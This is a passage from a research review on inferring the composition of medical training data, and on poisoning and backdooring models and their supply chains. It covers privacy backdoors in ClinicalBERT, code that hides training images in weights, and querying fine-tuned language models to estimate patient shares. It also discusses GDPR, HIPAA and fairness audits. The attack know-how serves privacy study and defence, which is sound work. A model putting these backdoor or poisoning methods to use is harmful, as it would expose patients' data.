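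An average of nine updates does not show which hospital treated which patients. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update, is meant to hide this from the server too. But it may not be enough. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks that single out one participant even when secure aggregation is used.

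### The firm that trains the model and the supplier of its code

A firm that trains the sepsis model on a central pool of patient records can count the women directly. It would need property inference only if the records left out sex or if it never saw the records, as in federated learning. In federated learning, the firm may run the server and receive each hospital's update separately, which is more informative than the average that participants see.

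The firm might still lack some of the background knowledge it needs. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) describes one attack that infers the make-up of the participants' data, for which the attacker must know the number of participants, the average number of labels and the number of records per label. It also describes an attack by Zhang and colleagues that infers the distribution of sensitive features with less background knowledge.

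A supplier of training code could carry out such an attack without direct access to the data, because the code processes the data during training. Song and colleagues showed in 2017 that malicious code could store training images in a classifier and let an outsider recover them from its predicted labels. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that compromised model code can let an attacker steal secrets, such as personal identifiers and financial records, from the data used to fine-tune a language model, even when the owner does all the training offline.

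Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, wrote code that copies training images into some of a model's weights and then freezes those weights, while the rest of the model learns to compensate. Anyone with the finished weights can recover nearly perfect copies of the images in less than a second, even after the owner has compressed or further trained the model. The researchers hid the code in an ordinary-looking utility module, and 93.3% of the participants in a user study failed to notice it.

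Both of these attacks steal individual records or secrets, not the proportion of patients in a group, but code that can hide a photograph could also hide a percentage. This would matter most in a secure research facility, where outside analysts can study patient records but can take away only approved results, such as a trained model. Kim and colleagues argue that audits at such facilities look for copied files and do not examine what a model's weights contain. Hiding a percentage this way would help a supplier who never enters the facility, but not an analyst who is allowed to count the women in the records, because the analyst could simply remember the figure.

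### The supplier of a pre-trained model

Hospitals with little data often start from a model that someone else trained on a large general dataset. They keep its early layers, which turn an image into a list of numbers called activations, and train new final layers on their own patients' data. Tian and colleagues showed that a malicious supplier can design the early layers to reveal whether the new training data include a certain kind of person.

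The supplier reserves some of the activations and trains the early layers to set them to zero for images without the property and to large values for images with it. This works because the change in a weight at each training step is proportional to the activation it multiplies. If a reserved activation is zero for every image the hospital uses, the weights attached to it get no updates from those images, but even a few images with the property will change them.

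An attacker who has the adapted model and knows its starting weights can check whether those weights changed. If the starting weights are unknown, the attacker can check whether the model's weights vary unusually widely. An attacker with only black-box access needs shadow models and a meta-classifier, and this method is somewhat less sensitive. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the black-box attack scored above 0.9 once at least 50 of 10,000 training images had the property. The white-box tests needed at most 20 such images to reach that score.

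The supplier contributes no records and never sees the hospital's data. But it needs many examples with and without the property for its own training, and must know which layers the hospital will leave unchanged. The manipulation lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

A careful hospital could detect the simplest version by checking for too many zeros among the activations. Methods for finding unusual records also often picked out more than 80% of the images with the property. Tian and colleagues then made a stealthier version, in which those methods usually found less than 10% of these images. This version was less sensitive, and its score on one task was still a little under 0.8 with more than 100 relevant images.

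All of these experiments used photographs of faces. The attack tested whether the training data included particular individuals, older people or Asian people, not how common they were. A supplier might use it to find out whether a hospital treats patients with a certain rare condition, but it would be a poor way to learn whether 40% or 60% of patients are women.

### A partner who receives a generative model

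A hospital may prefer to share a model that generates artificial patients rather than share its patient records. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing it step by step, are a popular choice. *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studied how the two parties to such an arrangement could harm each other.

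The receiver's attack is to generate samples and count. A good diffusion model produces groups in about the same proportions as its training data, so no poisoning or shadow models are necessary. Luo and colleagues bound the error that comes from counting a limited number of samples. If m is the number of samples and e is the error rate of the classifier that decides which samples have the property, the chance of missing the generated share by more than ε + e is at most

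2 exp(−2mε²).

With 150 samples, ε = 0.1 and e = 0.1, the chance of being wrong by 20 percentage points or more is just under 10%. The bound does not cover any difference between the generated data and the real data, but in the experiments that difference was usually less than five points.

The researchers trained models on digits, faces and census records with true shares from 10% to 90%, and estimated each share from 200 samples. Errors were typically under ten percentage points. They were 1.1 to 6.4 points for the share of white people among high earners in the census records, because race was a column in the data and required no classifier.

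The largest errors came from a classifier that guessed people's ages from their faces. It missed 20% of the younger group and counted 10% of the older group as younger, so it would estimate a younger share of 73% when the true share was 90%. A receiver who knew these two error rates could correct the estimate by subtracting 10 percentage points and dividing by 0.7.

The sharer can attack too, by training the diffusion model on a biased selection of real records. In one experiment, half of the training data consisted of face photographs chosen to link sex with the label "attractive". The receiver's classifier, trained on the generated faces, lost less than 3% of its accuracy, but the gap between how often it labelled men and women "attractive" grew by about 30 percentage points. Luo and colleagues suggest that the receiver could use property inference to check for such a bias.

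None of their data was medical, and they warn that CLIP, the general-purpose image model they used when they had no labelled examples, may do poorly on medical images. With tables of patient records, a receiver could often read the property directly.

### An outsider who can only send queries

An outsider who can query an ordinary classifier but cannot plant records has limited ability to infer properties of its training data. In Chase and colleagues' census experiments, an attack that used only predicted labels and no poisoning did little better than guessing. Language models can leak much more, because an outsider can prompt them to generate text that resembles their training data.

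The best medical evidence of this comes from PropInfer, Huang and colleagues' benchmark based on conversations between patients and doctors. To test whether an attacker could infer patients' sex, they adapted three open language models to sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. For diagnoses, they used 50,000 conversations with the original mix of patients. The attacker had each model generate 2,000 texts from each of three opening prompts, used ChatGPT to label the texts and counted how many had the property.

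The table gives the average error of this counting attack, in percentage points, for models based on Llama 3.

| Property | True share | Trained on whole conversations | Trained on doctors' replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female patient | 30% | 0.6 | 23.6 |
| Female patient | 50% | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Female patient | 70% | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Mental disorder | 5.1% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Digestive disorder | 12.7% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
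| Childbirth | 10.6% | 4.6 | 7.7 |

The estimates are very accurate for models trained on whole conversations, except for childbirth. About 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error for sex below two percentage points. This attacker needs no patient data, no shadow models and no knowledge of how the owner trained the model. Asking the model directly for the percentage gave poor estimates.

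Models trained only on the doctors' replies learn less about who the patients are. When asked to write a patient's message, they rely partly on their earlier training, and the original Llama 3 produced female patients about 63% of the time. This probably explains why the error was largest when the true share of female patients was 30%. For childbirth, the error was 7.7 points on a true share of 10.6%, which makes the estimate almost useless. Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had discouraged the model from writing about childbirth.

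For models trained on replies, the shadow-model attack's errors for sex were between 7 and 11 percentage points. It was more accurate than counting when the true share was 30% or 70%, but slightly less accurate at 50%. The attack required thousands of similar conversations and knowledge of the original model. When the researchers built the shadow models from Llama 3 and attacked a model based on Llama 1, the error rose to about 20 points for true shares of 30% and 70%, which an attacker could match by always answering 50%. Researchers have since begun to study defences, as in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026).

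An outsider could in principle plant records too. In their review, Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months, at a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000. The visits would enter the health records as genuine data. The researchers give this scenario their lowest confidence rating and say it has no precedent.

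### Which assumptions are hardest to meet?

None of these studies reports a real case in which someone poisoned a training set to learn its composition. This is only weak evidence that no one has done it, because a successful attack would leave the model working almost normally, giving its owner little reason to investigate. But a real attacker would face obstacles that the experiments mostly removed.

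The hardest requirement to meet is probably having data similar to the training set, which most experiments on classifiers gave the attacker. *FedDP-PALD* (2026) notes that real hospitals also differ in disease prevalence and in how they label records. Even Huang and colleagues, who split a single dataset, did not try the shadow-model attack on diagnoses, because it was difficult to build a second dataset that matched the first on several properties at once. Attacks that count generated samples mostly avoid this problem, so they are more realistic than attacks on classifiers.

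Repeated retraining is a serious obstacle for TRAPDOOR, because a company would have little reason to train a separate model for each level of poisoning. The attacks by Chase and colleagues and by Chaudhari and colleagues need only one trained model. Federated learning already involves repeated training rounds, but *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* notes that property inference becomes less effective when the training data keep changing. It is also unclear how often hospitals would update a shared model, and *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) finds little guidance in earlier studies on how to update one as new records accumulate.

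A contributing hospital can get query access more easily, because it would normally expect to use the model it helped to train. But the software might accept only real patients from the hospital's record system and show an alert instead of a probability. The hospital would then have to find enough suitable patients on its own wards or enter invented ones into a live clinical system.

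## Does leaking a dataset's composition harm patients' privacy?

If the curious hospital learns that 30% of the patients in the sepsis pool are women, it learns almost nothing about any one of them. Such a leak can still harm patients if the group is very small, the attacker already knows who is in the data, or all the data come from one clinic. Planted records can also expose individuals, a danger that is better documented.

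### The case that the risk is small

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that property inference poses no substantial privacy risk to the people in the data. Statisticians who protect published data usually worry about two kinds of disclosure: identity disclosure, which links a record to a person, and attribute disclosure, which reveals something confidential about a known person, such as a diagnosis. Property inference does neither, because its result describes the dataset. One of the paper's examples, taken from earlier studies, is inferring whether an image generator was trained mainly on pictures of white men. Such a leak might embarrass the company that made the generator, but it reveals hardly anything about a particular man in the pictures.

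Domingo-Ferrer complains more broadly that European rules treat releasing a model as if it were as risky as releasing the data. He thinks this pushes developers towards differential privacy, which he says can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more. This loss of accuracy is a weaker argument when the concern is property inference, since differential privacy would not hide the share of women in the dataset anyway.

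He grants an exception for federated learning, where a participant's data may concern only one person or a few people. If a phone trains a shared model on its owner's health measurements, any property of the phone's dataset is a fact about the owner.

### When the group is very small

The exception depends on the number of people, so it should apply outside federated learning too. Suppose a man is one of eight patients in the sepsis pool with a certain rare disease, and his neighbour knows this. If the neighbour learns from the model that two of the eight have HIV, he can put the man's chance of having it at 25%. If he learns that all eight have HIV, he knows that the man has it.

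Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership inference can reveal a diagnosis if everyone in the training set has the same disease. He does not consider that property inference could tell the attacker that they all do. This objection is logically sound, but it requires both attacks to work on the same model.

An attacker could also compare two versions of a model. Suppose a clinic has 40 patients, ten of them with HIV, and retrains its model after one more patient joins. If that patient has HIV, the share of patients with HIV rises from 25.0% to 26.8%. That change is smaller than many of the errors in Chaudhari and colleagues' estimates, and it would be negligible in a large dataset. Chase and colleagues also found that small training sets can make property inference less accurate for complex networks. The attack would therefore reveal the most about individual patients in small datasets, where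 it has the least experimental support.

Property inference comes closest to revealing a fact about one person when it tests whether a group is present in the training data at all. Abascal and colleagues note that a version of this test without poisoning is called "distributional membership inference". Such tests worked well on census data when a few records were planted, but the harm to patients is still hypothetical. If only one person in a town has a certain disease, and the town's hospital trained the model on its own patients, a positive result would suggest that this person was a patient there. If the disease is more common, the patients in the data could be anyone who has it.

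### Hospitals, insurers and stigma

Some facts about a dataset are sensitive because they reveal something about its owner. Huang and colleagues suggest that a hospital with many HIV patients might want to keep this private to avoid stigma, and that a company might not want competitors to know that it mainly serves people on low incomes. In the example from *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, an insurer that infers whether a hospital's records came from intensive care could use the answer to set terms or refuse cover unfairly.

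These cases are all hypothetical. The experiments in both papers measure how well an attacker can infer a share, and do not show anyone using that information to harm patients. The insurance case is a little strained, because an insurer that already covers the hospital's patients sees their diagnoses in their claims. An insurer deciding whether to enter a new area would learn more from the model.

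The HIV case is more persuasive, and Domingo-Ferrer's argument does not cover it. If people learn that most of a clinic's patients have HIV, an employer might reject anyone known to go there, including patients who do not have it. This could happen without anyone identifying a record. The harm depends on a link between the dataset and a recognisable place or community, and that link is weaker for data pooled from ten hospitals than for data from one clinic.

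### Planting records to expose one person

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) uses planted records to learn about individuals, and describes inferring a dataset's overall properties as a weaker goal. Its attacker wants to know whether a particular record is in the training data, and so has to make the model's output depend on whether that record is there. Planting many copies of the record would not help, because the model would then learn it either way.

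The easiest model to attack this way is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new record by majority vote among the most similar training records. Suppose it uses five neighbours, and the attacker wants to know whether the pool contains a certain woman's record, labelled "sepsis". The attacker plants four copies of her record, two labelled "sepsis" and two "no sepsis", plus an almost identical record labelled "no sepsis", and then queries the model with her record.

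- If the original is in the pool, the five nearest records are the original and its four copies, and "sepsis" wins by three votes to two.
- If it is not, the almost identical record takes the fifth place, and "no sepsis" wins by three votes to two.

As long as no other record is that close to hers, the attacker is always right.

Neural networks do not allow such a clean test, but poisoning still helped the attack. Tramèr and colleagues planted eight images, or 0.02% of the training data, in a standard set of small photographs. The attack then recognised 59% of target images that were in the training data, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of those that were not. Without poisoning, it recognised 7% at the same rate of false alarms.

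Poisoning also strengthened two other attacks. On the Adult census data, the attacker inferred a person's sex from the rest of the record, and poisoning raised the rate of correct detections thirtyfold. With a language model, the attacker tried to recover a secret six-digit number from the training text. Planting 64 sentences typically cut the number of guesses needed from 9,018 to 230. Overall, poisoning less than 0.1% of the data made the targeted attacks 10 to 100 times more effective.

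An attack on one person can use fewer planted records than an attack on a large group because it has to counteract only one genuine record. Poisoning also had the most effect on the records that had been safest and made ordinary records nearly as exposed as unusual ones.

None of these experiments used medical data, and the researchers did not try to disguise the planted records. The attacker also needs to know roughly what the target's record looks like. The curious hospital has records of its former patients, so it could try to find out whether one of them later went to another hospital in the pool. But the other hospital would have taken new measurements, so the attack would have to work despite differences between the two records. Tramèr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked with some uncertainty about the target.

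The same paper also considers an attacker who supplies half of the training data, as one of two hospitals training a model together might. This attacker could reduce the error rate of membership inference eightfold across all the other hospital's records. Using cryptography to hide the hospitals' records from each other during training would not prevent the attack, because the attacker follows the protocol and misbehaves only in its choice of records.

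### An audit of medical models

Membership inference can succeed against medical models even without poisoning. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk to individual patients in seven datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency-department records. Earlier audits usually reported one average for all records, which could hide a few patients at very high risk.

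For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then compared the confidence of the models that had trained on a record with that of the models that had not. If the two groups' confidence scores, converted to logits, have means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, the record's risk score is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The score is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. With invented standard deviations of 1, a gap of 0.2 between the means gives a score of 0.56, close to guessing, and a gap of 2 gives 0.92. A patient's score is the highest score among that patient's records.

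Average attack success was close to guessing, but every dataset had a small group of highly vulnerable patients. In a set of skin photographs, with each photograph treated as a separate patient, no patients had scores of at least 0.95 with a small network. The share rose to 1 in 10,000 with a larger network, 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer, and 1 in 10 when that transformer used images with twice the width and height. The last increase suggests that image detail matters as well as network size.

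These results weaken Domingo-Ferrer's argument that membership inference is also less dangerous than it seems. He cites a review that found no attack that was reliable and took little computation against an accurate model that did not overfit. The audited models were accurate, and the researchers had taken steps against overfitting. However, the researchers got the near-perfect scores by comparing 200 models, and an attacker would need another way to estimate the same confidence distributions.

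Knolle and colleagues also tried a low-compute attack on two public chest X-ray models, using one existing model for comparison. It scored 0.61 and 0.65 on average, where random guessing would score 0.5. The images inside and outside the training data came from different hospitals, so differences between the hospitals may partly explain these scores.

The attacker usually needs a patient's record, but sometimes part of it is enough. In the emergency-department data, some patients remained highly vulnerable when the attacker knew only 20 of the 64 features, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Learning that someone is in a general hospital's training data reveals little about them, but the harm is greater if the model predicts how cancer patients respond to treatment, because the attacker then learns that the person has cancer.

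### Which patients face the most risk

For several of the datasets, the researchers then compared the make-up of the most vulnerable 1% of records with that of the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Group | Frequency among the most vulnerable 1%, relative to the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Patients on Medicaid | 2.3 times |
| Emergency department | Black patients | 1.3 times |
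| Emergency department | Patients with cancer | 1.2 times |
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious of cancer | 12.8 times |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 8.6 times |

The result for suspicious findings is striking because the mammogram models predicted only breast density and had no labels for tumours.

Groups that made up a small part of a dataset were often over-represented among the most vulnerable records, although the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate. Property inference therefore has some bearing on individual privacy, because an attacker who learns that Medicaid patients are rare in a pool has a reason to try membership inference on them first. Group size would be a rough guide, and Knolle and colleagues did not test this strategy.

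### Privacy backdoors in pre-trained models

A supplier of a pre-trained model can make membership inference easier without contributing any records. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues gave their attacker a list of records that a victim might later use for training. The attacker alters the pre-trained model so that its error on those records is unusually high or low. After the victim trains the model further, its error on the listed records used in that training differs clearly from its error on the other listed records.

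One experiment used ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical notes. The researchers wrote 150 fake records linking invented patients to rare diseases, and targeted 75 of them. They then trained the model further on hospital data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack recognised 56% of the targets in the training data when the starting model was clean and 91% when it had a backdoor. The 56% rate for a clean model suggests that these records were unusually easy to recognise, so real notes might be safer.

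The backdoor also affected records that the attacker had not chosen. In an experiment with non-medical personal data, the attack recognised 66% of these records, compared with 5% when the starting model was clean. A hospital could therefore put its patients at risk by downloading a tampered model, even if the supplier had not targeted any particular patient.

### Facts about a dataset under European law

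The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The share of women in a large pool normally falls outside that definition, but a trained model can still contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issues guidance on the GDPR. Its opinion on AI models says a model can be called anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data from it and of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant (EDPB, 2024). In slides for a 2025 webinar, the EDPB (2025) listed attacks that a developer might test a model against, including membership inference and reconstruction of training data, but not property inference.

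The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain when a group fact becomes personal. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the board adopted them as a draft in July 2026 and the consultation was open until 30 October, so the final text may differ. Under the draft, an inference counts against anonymity if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and relies on the data rather than general knowledge. One way to check the last condition is to remove the person's record and see whether the inference still works. Like differential privacy, this check does not protect the share of women in a large pool.

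Aggregate results about small groups can fail the test. In one of the board's examples, a manager learns that everyone in a team answered a survey and that nobody gave the company culture more than 3 out of 5. The manager then knows that each member of the team has a critical view. In another example, a table shows the number of diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these details about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the data, may be able to work out the diagnosis.

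The draft mostly doesn't address harm to groups. A bank might use old loan records to conclude that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, then treat a new applicant with those attributes as high-risk. The board says the old dataset could still be anonymous because the applicant was never in it. The GDPR would cover what the bank concludes about the applicant, but not the general pattern.

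The draft is stricter about attacks on individuals. A dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so a low average risk, which Knolle and colleagues criticise as a measure, would not be enough. The board also warns against assuming that an attacker lacks a motive, and it does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. An agreement among the ten hospitals not to attack the sepsis model would therefore help only alongside technical protection.

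Whether data are personal can depend on who holds them, since one organisation may be able to identify people whom another cannot. In 2025 the European Commission proposed adding such a test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The member states' compromise text of 21 May 2026 removed the test, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and the proposal was still before the Council that June.

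### The United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) makes a similar distinction. Its Privacy Rule protects individually identifiable health information held by most health-care providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle it for them. The rule does not cover data that a hospital has de-identified. A hospital can de-identify data by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, as long as it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone, or by having a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

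The share of women in the sepsis pool would not normally identify anyone, so HIPAA would not protect it. HIPAA's list of identifiers does account for small groups. For example, a hospital may keep the first three digits of a patient's ZIP code in de-identified data only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people.

De-identifying data under HIPAA by removing columns doesn't suit a trained model, which has no columns. A hospital that wanted to show that its model fell outside HIPAA's Privacy Rule would probably need an expert's assessment, which would have to consider membership inference and perhaps include tests for rare groups. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR protects a hospital's case mix as a business secret, so the hospital would have to rely on contracts or trade-secret law for that.

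## Can the same leak be used to make clinical tools fairer?

A leak of a dataset's composition could help patients if it revealed that a model's training data included few people like them before doctors relied on the model. Sarkar and Maniatakos proposed TRAPDOOR for this purpose because most genomic data come from people of European descent, and institutions that pool their records may not know the overall mix. But a group's share of the data does not reliably predict how well a model works for that group, and anyone can already look up that share for the best-known cancer dataset.

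### Who is missing from genomic data

Genome-wide association studies look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a certain disease or trait. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90.53% of participants in these studies were of European ancestry by mid-2025. The University of Oxford, whose researchers run a public monitor of these studies, gives 89.31% for March 2020 and 95.67% for a later, unstated date. The figures probably vary so much because a person can be counted again in every study that uses their genome, so heavy use of one European biobank raises the European share.

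Non-European representation has improved somewhat when measured by studies instead of participants. The share of studies with more than 10% non-European participants rose from 23.2% before 2017 to 35.1% by the end of 2024, according to *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*.

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the source of TRAPDOOR's data, is somewhat more mixed. *Ancestry-specific predisposing germline variants in cancer* classified 9,899 of its patients by their DNA and found that 82.7% had European ancestry, 9.8% African and 6.6% East Asian. These shares vary widely between cancers. *Unveiling Disparities* found that Asian patients make up 42.7% of the main liver-cancer collection. But *MicroRNAs and Cancer Racial Disparities* reports that only four of TCGA's cancer types include more than 50 Asian patients, only five more than 50 Black patients, and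 none more than 50 Hispanic patients. TRAPDOOR estimates one share for the whole dataset, so it would miss these differences between cancers.

Newer collections have similar gaps. *Are different populations fairly represented in single-cell omic atlases?* reports that 78.3% of the Human Tumor Atlas Network's samples with a recorded ancestry come from Europeans, 17.3% from Africans, and 2.0% each from Asians and Latinos. Ancestry is missing for 12.3% of the network's samples.

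These gaps can affect care. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease. In one study that Pomales-Matos and colleagues review, scores predicted heart disease less well for people of African ancestry (0.66) than for white Europeans (0.77), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In another, genetic tests for inherited heart-muscle disease found a likely cause in 29.0% of white patients and 18.4% of patients from under-represented minorities. The tests were inconclusive for 24.6% and 39.8%, respectively.

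The number of participants from each group is only part of the explanation. South Asians scored 0.74 in the heart-disease study, almost as high as Europeans, although all non-European groups together make up less than a tenth of the participants in association studies. Genetic distance from the people in the original studies seems to matter more. Among African Americans in one biobank, this distance had a correlation of −0.88 with the accuracy of polygenic scores.

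### Does a group's share predict its accuracy?

The clearest medical example of harm from a missing group involves warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies between patients. In *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) trained small neural networks to predict the dose and varied the mix of white and Asian patients in the training data. The table gives the mean squared error for each group.

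| White patients in the training data | Error for white patients | Error for Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.15 | 6.77 |
| 90% | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 70% | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 1.27 | 0.95 |

The model's error for Asian patients was very high when the training data included none of them, but raising their share to 10% cut that error by more than three quarters. At 20%, the model was more accurate for Asian patients than for white ones, even though that dataset would count as heavily biased towards white patients under TRAPDOOR's rule.

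In a broader test, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*) took models already trained on a mixed dataset and trained them further on eleven equally sized versions of the data, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model detected fluid around the lungs equally well in older patients whether they made up all of the new training data or none of it. A skin-lesion model, by contrast, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the new data included none from that source.

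Three common explanations were poor predictors of which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data: a group's rarity in the original data, its low initial accuracy and its imbalanced labels. Alloula and colleagues suggest looking instead at how far apart the groups are in the model's internal features. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest difference between two groups in the probability of any one event.

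Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, no pattern of internal features is more than two percentage points more common in women than in men. A final layer that uses only those features will be about equally accurate for women and men with that diagnosis, whatever mix of patients it was trained on. The researchers prove a result of this kind for models that retrain only their final layer. For other models, they found a correlation and some early evidence that it is causal.

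Clinical language models show a similar pattern. Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, trained three models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The table shows results for one of them, GatorTron. F1 combines the share of predicted codes that were right with the share of true codes the model found. AUC, shown here out of 100, measures how well the model ranked true codes above false ones.

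| Patients | Share of the data | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69.0% | 60.5 | 94.1 |
| Black | 14.7% | 61.0 | 94.3 |
| Hispanic | 5.2% | 60.3 | 94.7 |
| Asian | 3.2% | 58.7 | 94.5 |
| Aged 18–29 | 7.5% | 44.3 | 95.2 |
| Aged 90 or over | 3.3% | 63.4 | 93.4 |

White patients accounted for more than two thirds of the data but did not have the best score on either measure. Patients under 30 had by far the lowest F1 but the highest AUC, while the opposite was true of patients over 90. Which group the model serves badly therefore depends on the measure. Jones and colleagues think imbalance affects performance, but they suspect that a group's similarity to the majority matters more.

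Models that write chest X-ray reports also break the expected pattern. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), the reports were almost always best for Black patients, who had fewer than half as many records as white patients. By contrast, *FairGen* (2026) found that ordinary training favoured majority groups, such as people with lighter skin, and that adding artificial images narrowed the gaps mainly by improving results for the group that had been doing worse.

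The evidence supports testing a model on any group that is absent or nearly absent from its training data. Above that level, a group's share of the data is a poor guide to the model's accuracy for that group, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data could still work worse for one group.

### What a planted backdoor costs

Backdoors also have honest uses. Sarkar and Maniatakos mention watermarks that identify a stolen network, traps that catch manipulated inputs, and tests of whether a company erased someone's data. In such a test, a user plants a backdoor through their own records, asks the company to delete those records, and checks whether the backdoor still works. The user learns only what happened to their own data. In TRAPDOOR, a collaborator learns about other institutions' records by altering a model that other people will use, and those institutions have not agreed to the alteration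 or the inference.

The alteration could hurt patients. In a logistic regression, TRAPDOOR's second trigger, a rare gene value, probably raises the lung cancer score even without the first trigger, and a real liver-cancer patient could have that value by chance. The permitted accuracy loss of just under one percentage point could mean nearly 100 more wrong predictions per 10,000 patients.

Other people could also exploit the triggers. Sarkar and Maniatakos see it as an advantage that the cloud can send the collaborator a small trigger instead of a whole record, but this also makes the trigger easy to pass on. Someone who learned the triggers could change a predicted tumour type if they could edit records, or use the attribute trigger to infer sex or race if they held genetic records that lacked them.

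The cloud provider could avoid most of this by training a separate copy of the model for the audit and deleting it afterwards. But a provider willing to do that has simpler ways to find out who is in the data.

Planted records can also reveal shares that do not matter, such as the share of records with a given value in Chase and colleagues' random column. An auditor who finds an imbalance this way still has to show that it affects anyone.

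### Auditing without planted records

Juarez and colleagues designed an audit that does not alter the model. The auditor needs data with the mix of patients that the model should have trained on, and must know roughly how the developer trained the model. The auditor trains a shadow model on the right mix, then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two models by their accuracy on batches of patients. If the classifier succeeds much more often with white patients than with Asian patients, the auditor suspects that one group was under-represented. The auditor repeats the test using only their own models to see how large a difference chance would produce.

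In the warfarin experiment, the auditor compared each model against models trained on an evenly split dataset and accepted a 10% false alarm rate. The audit caught every model trained only on white patients, 82% of those whose training data was 90% white, 38% at 80% white and 12% at 60%. Looking only for an accuracy gap caught fewer models, 63% at 90% white and 17% at 80%.

So the audit mostly works when a group is nearly absent from the training data, which is also when the absence did the most harm. A flag is less reliable if imbalance is rare. If one model in ten had an 80% white training set and the rest were balanced, then with the rates above, only about 30% of the flagged models would be imbalanced. The audit also relies on models being more accurate near their training records, so it should work better on overfitted models than on ones that generalize well.

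Juarez and colleagues make the best argument for wanting to know the composition of a model's training data. A developer who sees only an accuracy gap can say the task is harder for that group, but a group missing from the data suggests a fault in data collection. However, they also write that under-representation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for such a gap, and Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that collecting more records from the group will not always close it.

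### Could someone misuse the gaps?

Someone who knew which groups a dataset had few or no records of could use that knowledge to harm them. If the curious hospital learned that the sepsis pool held very few Asian patients, it could plant false records about Asian patients, knowing that few genuine records would contradict them. Someone who wanted a dosing model to fail could look for patients from a group that its training data lacked. An insurer might cite the gap to justify disregarding the model's recommendations for that group.

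Nobody seems to have demonstrated an attack that infers a gap in the training data and then uses it to harm the underrepresented group. In the closest work, by Luo and colleagues, a data supplier made a partner's classifier treat men and women more differently, but the supplier created the skew itself and so had nothing to infer. The warfarin results also suggest that a gap would be a poor guide for an attacker, who would do better to test the model on each group directly. Publishing a dataset's composition would create the same opportunity for misuse, but it would also warn doctors.

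### Publishing the mix and testing each group

The simplest alternative to using a leak is to publish a table of patient demographics. *Unveiling Disparities* found that four of six public cancer databases provided patients' race and ethnicity, including the TCGA portal that Sarkar and Maniatakos had used. But such a table cannot show the makeup of a private data pool, or of a model's training data if the developer used only part of a public dataset. Very detailed tables can also make patients in small groups identifiable.

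Testing accuracy by group comes closer to what patients need to know, and *One Size Fits None* (2025) argues that developers should report it routinely. Finding enough test patients is difficult, however. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) notes that a test set may have only a few dozen images for each combination of sex and age. If a model is right for 80% of 40 patients, its true accuracy could easily be from 68% to 92%, a range too wide to detect most gaps between groups. The paper proposes adding artificial images to the test set, which helps only if they resemble images of real patients.

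Hospitals also have to know which patients belong to which group. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, note that test data rarely include enough of this information. They evaluated algorithms that instead cluster patients whose records the model represents similarly, then check for clusters with poor results, and they concluded that the approach is practical. It could find weaknesses that demographic data would not reveal, such as poor results on images from one scanner, but like any test of accuracy it depends on correct labels.

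### Proving what the training data contained

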